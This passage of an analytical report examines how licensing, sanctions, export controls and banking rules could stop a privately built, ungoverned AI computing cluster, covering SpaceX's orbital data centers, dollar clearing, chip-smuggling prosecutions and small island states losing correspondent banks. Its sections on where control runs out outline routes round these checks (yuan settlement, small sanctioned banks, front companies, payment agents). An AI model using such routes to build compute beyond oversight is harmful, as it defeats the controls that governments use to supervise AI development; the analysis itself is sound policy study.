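The FAA can also turn down a payload that would endanger American national security or foreign policy interests. That gives the United States a broader ground for stopping an orbital cluster than it has for making a bank refuse a loan. A builder could look for a more lenient country to license the satellites, but would still need a rocket. An American launch company would need the FAA's permission wherever in the world it launched.

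A government with its own rockets could avoid all of this by launching without private insurance and accepting the risk of a claim from another state. Russia and China have the rockets to start such a project, though putting a gigawatt of computing in orbit would take many more flights than either country now makes.

### Starmind

SpaceX has sought permission at every step. It applied on 30 January 2026 to operate up to a million computing satellites, and the FCC, the American communications regulator, opened the plan to public comment within days (FCC, 2026). Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society objected. On 25 November the FCC approved the project, now called Starmind, and described the approval as the first American licence for a constellation of orbital data centers.

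Under the licence, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026), SpaceX must have its first satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040. It loses the authorisation if it misses these deadlines. At 120 kilowatts per satellite, the reference cluster would take up 8,300 satellites, less than 1% of the total. The full constellation would have the computing power of 120 reference clusters.

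SpaceX plans to fly the satellites at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres, as New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes, but the FCC has accepted its debris-limiting plan only for altitudes below 600 kilometres. To go higher, SpaceX must apply again with a final plan.

SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, another filing for its listing, says the company still needs the FAA's approval for every launch and foreign regulators' permission to use radio frequencies in their countries. After an accident, the FAA can ground a rocket until it has approved the repairs, and it has done so after several test flights of Starship, the rocket meant to carry Starmind.

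Other governments can also apply pressure through assets on the ground. Moneywise reports that in August 2024 a Brazilian court froze Starlink's assets in Brazil over a dispute with X, the social network that Elon Musk also owned.

The best-funded orbital project is therefore a poor example of escape from regulation, since its licence makes SpaceX answerable to an American regulator. However, the published conditions concern radio interference, debris and deadlines, and none limits what SpaceX may train on the satellites. The regulator could enforce such a limit only if the law gave it the power.

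### The cost of putting chips in orbit

Orbit would also add costs that a site on land avoids. SpaceX says its computing satellites will make economic sense at scale only if Starship becomes fully reusable, meaning the same rocket can fly repeatedly with little work between flights. Head Topics' *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay* gives an estimate of $200 per kilogram for the break-even launch price, but this is weak evidence because the article is on a news aggregator and its title confuses Starmind with a competitor's network.

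The launch price has a large effect on the total cost. If a satellite weighed five tonnes, launching it at $200 per kilogram would cost $1 million, compared with $3.6 million for its chips and servers. At $2,000 per kilogram, the launch would cost $10 million, nearly three times as much as the chips and servers. Launching all 8,300 satellites would cost about $8 billion at the lower price and $83 billion at the higher one.

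The owner would then have to keep paying for replacements. SpaceX expects its satellites to wear out before the computers they carry, so some working chips would be lost with each retired satellite. An owner can keep old chips running on land for years after suppliers refuse to sell new ones, but keeping the same capacity in orbit would require new satellites, chips and launches.

Existing experiments are tiny by comparison. Google launched a test satellite in October 2026 with four of its own AI chips and 1,000 watts of solar power, according to Tom's Hardware, and China launched one called Supercomputing-1 in September. Producing a gigawatt would take a million satellites like Google's.

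## How sanctions and money-laundering rules reach a payment for chips

A builder who needs neither a loan nor insurance still has to pay for the chips. Suppose an overseas buyer owes an American server maker $1 billion, which at the reference cluster's prices would buy about 10,000 Rubin chips with their servers. Thirty such payments would equip the whole cluster. The invoice will almost certainly be in dollars, and dollar payments between countries usually pass through the United States, even when neither party is American.

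### The route of the money

The buyer's bank, which might be in a small offshore state, has no account at the Federal Reserve. It keeps its dollars in New York at a correspondent bank, which holds accounts and makes payments for banks in other countries. The buyer's bank sends its instruction over SWIFT, a Belgian messaging network that carries no money. The correspondent then deducts $1 billion from the account of the buyer's bank and sends it to the server maker's bank through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or CHIPS, a private system that large banks own. Settling a payment through banks in the United States like this is called dollar clearing. If the correspondent is also the server maker's bank, it moves the money from one account to another on its own books, but the transfer still takes place in the United States.

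| Step | Main checks | Main law |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's bank | Who the buyer is, who owns it, where the money came from | Anti-money-laundering and sanctions law of the bank's own country |
| Correspondent bank | Whether the buyer's bank has proper controls; names in the payment message | US sanctions and the Bank Secrecy Act |
| Clearing system | Format of the message and funds of the sending bank | US sanctions, which bind the banks on both sides |
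| Server maker's bank | Whether the payment fits the seller's usual business; names; signs of an illegal export | US sanctions, the Bank Secrecy Act and export controls |

Nobody on this route sees the whole deal. The buyer's bank should know its customer well, but the correspondent bank mostly knows the buyer's bank. The payment message names the payer and the payee and may give an invoice number, but it does not have to mention chips or their destination. The server maker knows what it is shipping, but may have only the buyer's word about where the servers will end up. A bank would learn more if it issued a letter of credit, a promise to pay once the seller produces the shipping documents, but a rich buyer can send a transfer instead.

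If a name in the message matches the US sanctions list, the American bank has to freeze the money or send it back, depending on the sanctions programme. A returned payment delays the builder. If the bank freezes the money, the builder loses the use of $1 billion, perhaps for years, and gets no chips for it.

Anti-money-laundering rules would seldom stop a builder with a lawful fortune. The main exception is that US law treats sending funds into the country to promote certain offences as money laundering, even if the funds are clean. Smuggling goods out of the country is one of those offences. A billion dollars of lawful profit could therefore lead to a laundering case if it paid for an illegal export. The provision doesn't apply to a legal export, whatever the buyer plans to compute.

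### Sanctions that reach through New York

Primary sanctions apply to the sanctioning state's people and companies, and to any transaction that touches its territory. American primary sanctions reach unusually far because a dollar sale between two foreign companies touches American territory when the payment clears through New York.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list of blocked persons. Under its 50% rule, a company is also blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, even if the company is not on the list. Two blocked investors with stakes of 30% and 20% are enough. The rule also applies through layers of companies. If a blocked person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, then B is blocked too, although the blocked person's economic share of B is only a quarter. A blocked person who runs a company but owns 49% of it does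 not trigger the rule, though OFAC urges caution in dealing with such companies.

For an ungoverned cluster, this means that one investor can spoil the whole payment.

The case against the French bank BNP Paribas is the best-known example of how far primary sanctions extend. In June 2014 the bank pleaded guilty to moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system between 2004 and 2012 for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Its staff had removed or left out details that would have led American banks to stop the payments. BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion, slightly more than it had moved. New York's banking regulator also barred parts of the bank from clearing dollars for a year, starting in 2015.

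Many of the underlying deals were lawful in France. The bank broke American law because it sent payments through New York, so the case concerned primary sanctions, although people often cite it as an example of secondary ones. It also shows how slow enforcement can be. The payments had gone on for eight years, twice as long as the reference cluster would keep its chips.

### Threatening the foreign bank

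Under secondary sanctions, the United States threatens to penalise foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party, even if the deal has no American link, is not in dollars and breaks no law where it takes place. For a bank, the usual penalty is losing its correspondent accounts in the United States and with them its ability to handle dollars.

The threat of being cut off from the dollar can deter a bank even when the penalty is unlikely. Suppose a bank would earn 0.1% on the chip payment, or $1 million, and would lose $1 billion of profit if the Treasury cut it off. Handling the payment makes sense only if the chance of being cut off is below one in a thousand. Few compliance officers would promise that the risk is that low for a customer they barely know. A bank with no dollar business to lose could accept a much higher risk.

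President Biden used this threat against banks that were helping Russia buy military supplies. His executive order of 22 December 2023 let the Treasury sanction foreign banks for significant transactions involving Russia's military industry, including sales of semiconductors and machine tools. A bank could be sanctioned even if it didn't know what a payment was for. In June 2024 the Treasury broadened the definition of military industry to cover nearly everyone it had blocked over the war.

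Banks reacted within weeks, before the Treasury had penalised any of them under the order. Compared with a year earlier, Turkish exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024, and Chinese exports fell by about 16% in March and 14% in April. The evidence for the United Arab Emirates comes mostly from traders. Reuters reported in March 2024 that Russian oil companies were waiting weeks or months for payments as banks in the Emirates, Turkey and China asked for more paperwork, and that some Emirati banks had suspended accounts.

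These figures cover all sorts of trade, most of it not military, which suggests that banks refused much more than the order required. Banks may not have caused all of the fall, because Chinese exports to Russia had been unusually high a year before. Those exports also recovered, and for the whole of 2024 they were about 4% above 2023, partly because traders found smaller banks and payment agents that would handle the payments for a fee.

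A cluster's builder could afford such fees. An agent's 5% fee would add $1.5 billion to the $30 billion cost of chips and servers, which is less than the extra interest the builder would pay each year on a loan at 16% instead of 7%. The delays might do more harm, since chips lose value while they sit unused.

The experience of early 2024 suggests that if a president issued a similar order against ungoverned computing, large banks would start refusing payments almost at once. A builder who needed a year to take delivery of the chips might then be able to pay for only some of them.

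### What export controls require of a bank

Export controls give banks a duty that depends on the goods as well as the customer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, not to be confused with the Bank for International Settlements) runs these controls. *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) sets out what the bureau expects of banks.

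The central rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone to finance or service goods under US export control while knowing that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules involving those goods. It applies to banks of any nationality, in any country and any currency. It covers American goods wherever they are and many foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of a violation, and the Bureau may infer it if a bank deliberately avoids finding out. A bank may still finance a shipment that has a licence or doesn't need one.

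The Bureau recommends that banks check names in real time only against its most serious lists, and only for cross-border payments that probably relate to exports. Otherwise, it wants banks to review payments afterwards for warning signs, such as a customer who won't say who will use the goods, an address shared with a blacklisted company, or a last-minute change in which country the money comes from. A bank that can't explain a warning sign should make no further transactions with the parties, or it risks breaking the law itself.

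The first $1 billion for the cluster could therefore go through before anyone looked at it closely. If the bank's review then found a problem, 29 payments would remain, and the bank would have good reason to refuse them. A builder who placed one large order would face fewer reviews, though a $30 billion payment would be hard for any bank to miss.

Banks must also report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Hdeel Abdelhady, a lawyer who advises on the rules, calls banks both intermediaries and "regulatory gatekeepers" in *New BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices for Compliance* (2024), because they see so much transaction data. After a bank files a report, the Bureau may send the bank information of its own. The bank then has knowledge in the legal sense, and the Bureau expects it to stop financing the illegal trade, by closing the account if necessary.

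### Commerce's rules for chips

In May 2025 the Bureau published further warning signs for sellers in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. They include a customer who never bought advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, or whose data center lacks the power and cooling to run them. The Bureau also wants extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more. The reference cluster is a hundred times that size, so no seller could plausibly treat it as routine.

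The Bureau uses that scrutiny to find out whether the site will train models for companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes, where the models could serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. It does not ask whether any government supervises the training.

In the same guidance, the Bureau warns more broadly that it can put foreign companies on its Entity List for acting against American security or foreign policy interests, even if they broke no export rule. Sellers must get a licence before supplying a listed company. The law firm Crowell & Moring observes that this works as a kind of secondary sanction. The Bureau could use this existing power to list the owner of an ungoverned cluster. However, a company on the Entity List loses only its supply of controlled goods. The listing doesn't by itself bar it from using a bank, whereas a company on the Treasury's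 list can't pay its electricity bill in dollars.

The Entity List has also been weak on ownership, because listing a parent company did not affect its separately incorporated subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Bureau adopted an affiliates rule modelled on OFAC's 50% rule. Like OFAC's, the new rule adds stakes together and ignores control without ownership, but it exempts US companies and doesn't cover everyone on the Treasury's list, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. Once the rule applies, a seller who checks only the customer's name can no longer be sure that the sale is legal.

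The rule isn't in force. The Bureau suspended it for a year in November 2025, and on 9 November 2026 extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) describes the original suspension as part of a deal in which China suspended its own limits on rare earth mineral exports, so the reason had little to do with whether the rule worked. A government could suspend a rule against ungoverned clusters in the same kind of deal.

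A week after extending the suspension, the Bureau announced controls on computing that foreign companies rent remotely. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data center, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Even if a Rubin chip counted for no more than an H100, the reference cluster would have almost 400 times the threshold performance. Linked data centers count as one, and chips already installed can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to such a company.

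The same rule requires the new licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and it also covers Brazil. It exempts recipients with an American headquarters or parent if they meet reporting requirements. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It doesn't name foreign banks, but General Prohibition 10 makes a foreign bank liable if it knowingly finances a breach. Each new licence requirement for chips therefore adds to the payments that banks must refuse. If Washington required a licence for every very large cluster, as it does for some Gulf buyers, it could make banks refuse payments for unlicensed clusters without having to pass a banking law.

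### Who caught the smugglers

Three recent cases give some idea of how well these rules work against people who set out to break them.

| Case | Goods | Period | What stopped or exposed it | Share of the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers, charged in New York | About $2.5 billion of servers | About October 2023 to late 2025 | Not public | 8% of the hardware cost |
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of chips, including attempted exports | October 2024 to May 2025 | Commerce agents stopped a shipment | 0.5% of the hardware cost |
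| B300 servers, Taiwan | 130 servers, probably 1,040 chips | September 2025 to May 2026 | Coast guard investigators and customs | 0.3% of the chips |

In the largest case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside contractor with sending servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, Fortune reported in March 2026. Super Micro itself is not a defendant. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that at least $510 million of the servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At that pace, about $170 million a week, moving the reference cluster's $30 billion of hardware would take roughly three and a half years.

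Suppliers and officials did check, but the indictment accuses the contractor of misleading a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the servers after they had left for China, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, and the manager is a fugitive. The co-founder denies the charges, and his trial has moved to March 2027, as Patel reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

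The Texas case is more informative about banks. Hao Global received over $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, according to the Houston prosecutors' announcement, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the chief prosecutor describing it as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". The company had been inactive for ten years before it began buying chips. An inactive company that suddenly receives tens of millions of dollars from abroad is a standard example of suspicious activity, and the transfers began in the same month that the Bureau issued its guidance to banks.

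Commerce agents stopped one of its shipments, containing 32 chips, in Atlanta in February 2025, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. In all, about $50 million of chips reached China. In a related case, an undercover agent watched workers relabel chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and the authorities seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

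Super Micro sold 130 servers to a company in Taiwan, and when the last 56 were due to leave for Japan, customs demanded an export permit. United Daily News reports that false documents in the application led investigators to the people involved. Prosecutors indicted eight people in August 2026. They say a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch hid that the buyer was short of funds and that the money was coming from companies in mainland China. At least one of the eight denies wrongdoing. Nvidia and Super Micro had visited the site in September 2025 without discovering the problem.

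None of these public accounts attributes an investigation to a bank. But American law forbids banks to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report, so such a report could have started any of the investigations. Still, where the outcome is known, the payments went through and problems arose later, over the goods.

The prosecuted cases are probably a small part of the trade. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all of those were H100s sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what Meta achieved when it trained Llama 3, their combined speed would be

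140,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 5.6 × 10^19 operations a second.

The reference cluster would reach 3 × 10^20 at the cautious 10^15 per chip assumed earlier. A year of smuggling into China would therefore supply less than a fifth of one reference cluster. The upper end of the range could be much higher, but smuggling on this scale serves many buyers at many sites, and gathering the chips in one place would make them easier to find.

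### A lender on the blacklist

The United States has now acted against a company that lent to a chip buyer. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six linked firms on the Entity List, after an investigation begun in 2024 into whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. One of the six firms was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Mediafax's *Scandalul Nvidia se extinde la Alibaba și Megaspeed* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Apex lent money in 2024 to a Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed, which pledged its entire business as security. The affiliate had assets of about $2.14 billion. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and promises to contest the listing.

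Here a technology customer, rather than a bank, provided the finance, and the authorities took about two years to respond. Their response may also be weak. Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) cites Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who says the listing has no effect because Commerce left out the provision that would extend it to chips made abroad. He may be overstating this, because the licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia had taken effect days earlier. MeriTalk reports that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025, well before the government acted.

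### Farrell and Newman on control of networks

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the best-known account of why the United States can do any of this. Farrell and Newman argue that a network that looks decentralised can end up depending on a few hubs. A bank, for example, gains most by connecting where other banks already connect, so the busiest hubs get busier. Those hubs are in particular countries, and a state with legal authority over a hub, and the agencies and laws to use that authority, gains two kinds of power over everyone else on the network.

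Farrell and Newman call a state's ability to watch what passes through a hub the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see every cell. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records of payment messages to trace terrorist money. The chokepoint effect is the power to shut others out of the hub. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the EU, under heavy American pressure, required it to.

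Their argument explains the $1 billion payment fairly well. New York is the hub, American banks keep the records, and the Treasury can cut off a foreign bank that misbehaves. But a hub doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a suspicious payment. The $50 million sent to Hao Global passed through the most closely watched financial system in the world, and the record of it was useful mainly to prosecutors.

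The argument fits the supply of chips at least as well as it fits money. A buyer who can't pay in dollars can try another currency, but few suppliers other than Nvidia could provide 300,000 frontier chips. If a government could guard only one of the two hubs, the evidence so far favours guarding the chip supply.

### Where the control runs out

Paying in yuan avoids New York. CIPS, China's system for cross-border yuan payments, handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, roughly 43% more than in 2023. That is around 700 billion yuan per working day, or a twentieth of what CHIPS handles in dollars. It would still be enough for a cluster, since the entire $30 billion for chips and servers would be less than a third of one day's traffic.

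The seller is a harder obstacle than the currency, because an American server maker needs the same export licence whatever currency it accepts. A bank that knowingly handles the payment for an illegal sale also breaks General Prohibition 10, whether the payment is in yuan or dollars. Yuan settlement therefore helps most when the chips are already in China or come from a Chinese manufacturer. Head Topics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of a Chinese central bank registry, which records up to 764 AI servers and modules worth $270 million that companies tied to a former Megaspeed executive had financed inside China. The records don't show whether the machines contained banned chips, but they are evidence of a market for financing AI hardware where the US Treasury can't question banks or freeze accounts. Chinese regulators can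 see that market, so a builder who relied on it would be under their supervision instead.

Small banks with no American business have little to lose from secondary sanctions. The Treasury cut off China's Bank of Kunlun in 2012 for dealing with Iranian banks, and for years afterwards it served as the main channel for China's payments to Iran. In July 2025 the EU blacklisted two rural banks near China's border with Russia for helping Russia evade sanctions. A bank like that could process a few million dollars for machine parts without much scrutiny. But a single $1 billion payment might be large compared with its whole balance sheet, and the seller's bank would have to accept money from it. Stablecoins can bypass correspondent banks entirely, but they also require a seller who will accept them.

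Front companies exploit banks' reliance on what customers tell them. A bank that has a plausible name, owner and invoice has done most of what the rules require. Lying to a bank is itself a crime, and in November 2026 a New York jury convicted the Chinese equipment maker Huawei of charges that included defrauding banks, in a case that partly concerned its business in Iran (The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026)). Prosecutors had announced the charges in early 2019, sentencing will not take place until September 2027, and Huawei plans to appeal. Throughout the case, it has remained one of the world's largest makers of telecoms equipment. Such a prosecution is a serious matter for a company that wants to stay in business for decades, but the risk of one might not deter someone who wants only a single training run.

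Overuse is a slower problem. In 2016 Jacob Lew, then US Treasury Secretary, warned that if sanctions made business with the United States too risky or complicated, companies would learn to do without the American financial system. Farrell and Newman expect the same reaction from governments, which have reason to bypass a hub once someone has used it against them. The growth of CIPS fits that prediction, but it doesn't prove that countries are abandoning the dollar. In 2025 the dollar was still on one side of nearly nine in ten foreign exchange trades, and China's limits on moving money in and out of the country keep the yuan from replacing it.

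Banks protect themselves by de-risking, which means dropping a whole class of customers or a whole country instead of judging each customer. After a penalty like BNP Paribas's, a correspondent bank that earns a few hundred thousand dollars a year from a small island's banks has little reason to keep them. Losing correspondent banks makes it harder for a builder on the island to send $1 billion to a server maker, but it also leaves the island's government with less to lose if it offends the United States.

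## Small island states that are losing their banks

Between 2011 and 2022 the Pacific islands lost about 60% of their correspondent banking relationships, according to The Star's *World Bank lifeline for Pacific islanders* (2024). The average loss worldwide was half that, according to the World Bank (2024). An island government with few correspondent banks left might turn away an ungoverned cluster for fear of losing those too. Or it might welcome the cluster, because the operator could pay it more each year than the island produces.

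### Why banks leave

A correspondent bank must check that each client bank knows its own customers. As St. Jean (2026) explains in *Banked, But for How Long?*, these checks cost about the same however small the client is, while the income from the client depends on how much money it moves. If the checks on one small bank cost $500,000 a year and the correspondent earns 0.1% on each payment, it needs $500 million of payments a year to break even. Formal remittances to all the Pacific island countries were about $1.4 billion in 2023, according to FBC News' *Pacific remittance fees soar*, so at that rate they would support fewer than three such relationships. Trade and tourism bring in more payments, but many small banks share the total.

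Banks with branches in small countries face similar costs. *Banked — But by Whom?* (St. Jean, 2026) recounts how the Canadian bank Scotiabank sold its operations in nine small Caribbean markets from 2018 because regulation and the technology needed to comply with it had made them uneconomic. Fear of a penalty like BNP Paribas's is another reason to leave.

A cluster would solve the revenue problem. At a fee of 0.1%, a correspondent bank would earn $30 million from payments for $30 billion of chips and servers. But the payments would also increase the bank's fear of penalties, because it would have to explain to its regulator why a tiny country was suddenly sending billions of dollars abroad.

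The figures on lost correspondent banking relationships are getting old. *Cross-border payments* (Smets, 2025), a speech for the Bank for International Settlements, shows a decline in every region, but its data stop in 2022. The Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an effort to collect newer data from four countries, of which only Samoa had finished by the end of 2025. In the Caribbean, 21 of the 23 banks in a 2017 survey had lost at least one correspondent. The Atlantic Council, an American research group, found that Belize, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Dominica, the Bahamas and Jamaica had each lost more than 40% of their correspondents since 2011.

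A bank that loses one correspondent can often find another. The 2017 IMF working paper *Loss of Correspondent Banking Relationships in the Caribbean* found little damage to the region's economies because banks had several correspondents or replaced the ones they lost, though they paid much more for the service. A country is in danger when it has hardly any correspondents left. GlobalCapital's *Banking crisis looms in Caribbean and Central America* quotes Camillo Gonsalves, a minister in Saint Vincent, as saying his country was "one or two terminations away from a real crisis".

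### Blacklists for countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, can worsen a country's position by listing it. Its grey list covers countries that have serious gaps in their controls and have agreed to fix them. In October 2026, its blacklist included only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) says that FATF does not ask for extra checks on every customer in a grey-listed country, and that American banks must judge each relationship by its risk. This corrects St. Jean's claim that correspondents are expected to apply extra checks automatically to banks there. Still, a correspondent bank that barely covers its costs may prefer to end a relationship rather than do more work.

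FATF grey-listed Papua New Guinea in February 2026. As many as 30 banks have ruled out lending to the country's large Papua LNG gas project. An anti-money-laundering researcher quoted in *PNG one step away from blacklist, warns global money laundering watchdog* (Selby, 2026) suspected that the listing was a major reason, but this is doubtful because banks had been refusing the project on climate grounds for years. The head of Kina Bank expected its correspondent banks to stay, according to *Banks see positive side to Papua New Guinea’s greylisting* (Business Advantage PNG), though he had an incentive to sound confident.

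Belize, on the Caribbean coast of Central America, fared much worse, losing 83% to 87% of its correspondent banking relationships in 2015 and 2016. Bank of America and others dropped its largest banks during those years. Belize had a large offshore banking sector, and FATF's Caribbean counterpart had already found serious weaknesses in the country's controls. Belize then reformed, and by 2025 evaluators rated it compliant with 38 of FATF's 40 recommendations, according to St. Jean.

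Small states therefore change their laws under this kind of pressure. But Belize took about ten years, more than twice the working life assumed for the reference cluster's chips. FATF also judges countries on how they handle financial crime, so a state with excellent controls could host an ungoverned cluster and stay off both lists. Governments that wanted to list such hosts would have to change FATF's standards or create a separate list.

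### How Nauru kept a bank

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 12,000 people, uses the Australian dollar. It was a haven for money laundering in the 1990s and early 2000s, and the Australian bank Westpac later left because of laundering concerns, according to Stephen Dziedzic of the broadcaster ABC. Bendigo Bank, a smaller Australian lender, arrived in 2015, shortly before Westpac left, and became the island's only bank.

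In November 2023 Bendigo Bank announced that it would leave Nauru by the end of 2024, although no regulator had ordered it to. In a joint statement with Nauru's government, the bank said that it wanted to simplify its business and that Nauru was its only operation abroad (Bendigo Bank, 2023).

Nauru switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in January 2024. Soon afterwards a large delegation from the state-owned Bank of China came to discuss the island's banking problem. A source in Nauru told Dziedzic that the bank wanted to open a branch, although he couldn't confirm a definite offer. Bendigo put off its departure until June 2025, while Australian officials pressed other banks to take its place. Bank of China later signed a memorandum of understanding with Nauru, but it didn't get the business.

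On 9 December 2024, the day Australia and Nauru signed a treaty, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced its commitment to provide banking services in Nauru. Jones (2024), Australia's minister for financial services, called the commitment an outcome of the government's discussions with banks. The Lowy Institute's *New treaty ties Nauru Australia banks security telecommunications* says Australia did not pay the bank to go. The new agency opened in August 2025. According to the Nauru Department of Finance's *Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, the department runs the agency to the bank's standards, and Australia's bank regulator supervises the bank. Anyone who paid local wages through Nauru's only bank would therefore be using an Australian bank.

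Under the *Nauru-Australia treaty*, Australia supports Nauru's access to the international financial system. In return, Nauru must tighten its financial controls, get Australia's agreement before making any arrangement with another state or entity over banking or telecommunications infrastructure, and consult Australia about ports, aviation and energy. A gigawatt cluster on Nauru would need its own power plant, a port able to land heavy equipment and probably a data cable. Nauru would need Australia's agreement to any such arrangement for the cable, but would only have to consult Australia about the port and power plant.

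If Australia and Nauru can't settle a dispute within six months, either may suspend its obligations under their treaty. Australia could therefore stop supporting Nauru's banking long before a builder finished a cluster. The Parliament of Australia (2025) reported that its treaties committee recommended ratification in September 2025 and that Australia's support for Nauru was worth more than A$140 million over five years.

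Nauru is still interested in other partners despite the treaty. In August 2025 Australia was examining whether Nauru's A$1 billion development agreement with a Chinese company broke the treaty, according to The Tribune's *Australia probes Nauru's USD 1 Billion deal with Chinese firm*. The report is third-hand. The agreement's value, about US$650 million, is roughly four times Nauru's annual GDP.

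### Schemes to keep the islands connected

The World Bank approved a $68 million project for seven Pacific countries in August 2024, to run until 2030. The World Bank's *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific* (2025) lists funding of $77 million for eight countries, probably because Solomon Islands had joined. The project will pay for advice on money-laundering controls and hire an emergency provider to make payments for banks that lose their correspondents.

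Progress has been slow. The project had used 0.6% of its money by the end of 2025, and the Pacific Islands Forum planned to sign a contract with the emergency provider by June 2026. In May 2026 the Asian Development Bank still described the loss of correspondent banks as a growing problem (Komai, 2026). Fiji's central bank governor gave a similar warning in October.

Australia committed A$10.7 million over two years to digital identity systems and customer checks in the Pacific, according to DFAT's *Opening of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia’s presence in Nauru* (2025), a minister's speech. Australia also promised ANZ a guarantee of up to A$2 billion in return for the bank's commitment to stay in the region for ten years.

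These schemes give an island a banking service it would not want to lose, so a threat to withdraw that service over an ungoverned cluster would carry more weight. But an emergency provider would also reduce the harm if an ordinary bank left because of the cluster. To use the provider, a bank must show that it has lost a correspondent and that it meets standards on money laundering and other risks, but those standards do not mention computing on the island.

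### The cluster and its host

The reference cluster would cost far more than the annual GDP of either Nauru or Belize. The figures for GDP and Belize's bank assets are approximate.

| | Nauru | Belize |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | $160 million | A little over $3 billion |
| Banking assets | None of its own; Commonwealth Bank holds the deposits | $2 billion to $3 billion |
| Cluster's cost ($50 billion) | About 310 times GDP | About 15 times GDP |
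| Cluster's yearly electricity bill ($1.3 billion) | About 8 times GDP | About 40% of GDP |
| A site fee of 1% of the cluster's cost a year ($500 million) | About 3 times GDP | About 15% of GDP |

No bank in either country could lend a useful part of the money. The combined assets of Belize's banks would cover about a twentieth of the cluster's cost.

A government that feared losing its last bank would have strong reasons to refuse even a $500 million fee. Nauru imports most of its food and fuel, and without a bank its people could not easily pay for them or receive their wages. Money from the cluster might not fix this, because a bank worried about losing access to dollars would not stay for a generous fee. Ministers might also have personal savings and property in Australia they didn't want to risk.

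But someone would have to make the threat and be willing to carry it out. Current law wouldn't require any bank to leave. Australia could press Commonwealth Bank to go, but the Australian government spent more than a year finding Nauru a bank because it didn't want Bank of China there. Cutting Nauru off would hurt its 12,000 people and make Bank of China an option again. If Nauru's government understood this, it might not believe the threat. Australia could more easily withhold its aid, but that aid is only about $18 million a year, less than 4% of the site fee in the table.

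### Where the owner keeps the money

The cluster's owner may hardly need the island's bank. The owner could keep the money for chips in Singapore or another large financial center and pay the supplier from there. The island's bank would handle only local wages, fees and supplies. If the site employed 300 people at an average of $100,000 a year, wages would total $30 million a year, a thousandth of the cost of the hardware. Many of the employees would be foreigners with bank accounts in their home countries.

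If Nauru's bank closed, its citizens would suffer much more than the owner. The closure would stop the project only if it changed the mind of Nauru's government. To stop the owner's payments directly, a government would have to act through the bank in the larger financial center, which has more to lose and better compliance staff.

HavenCo, founded in 2000, is a small precedent for separating a computing site from its owner's finances. It rented out servers on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform off the English coast whose occupants call it an independent country. Press reports at the time put HavenCo's seed money at about $1 million. Ryan Lackey, a founder, told the hacker conference DEF CON in 2003 that it had attracted only about ten customers, mostly online casinos. Even casinos that regulators can't reach need somebody to process their customers' payments. Lackey concluded that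 sovereignty was worth little without commercial support from banks and other businesses.

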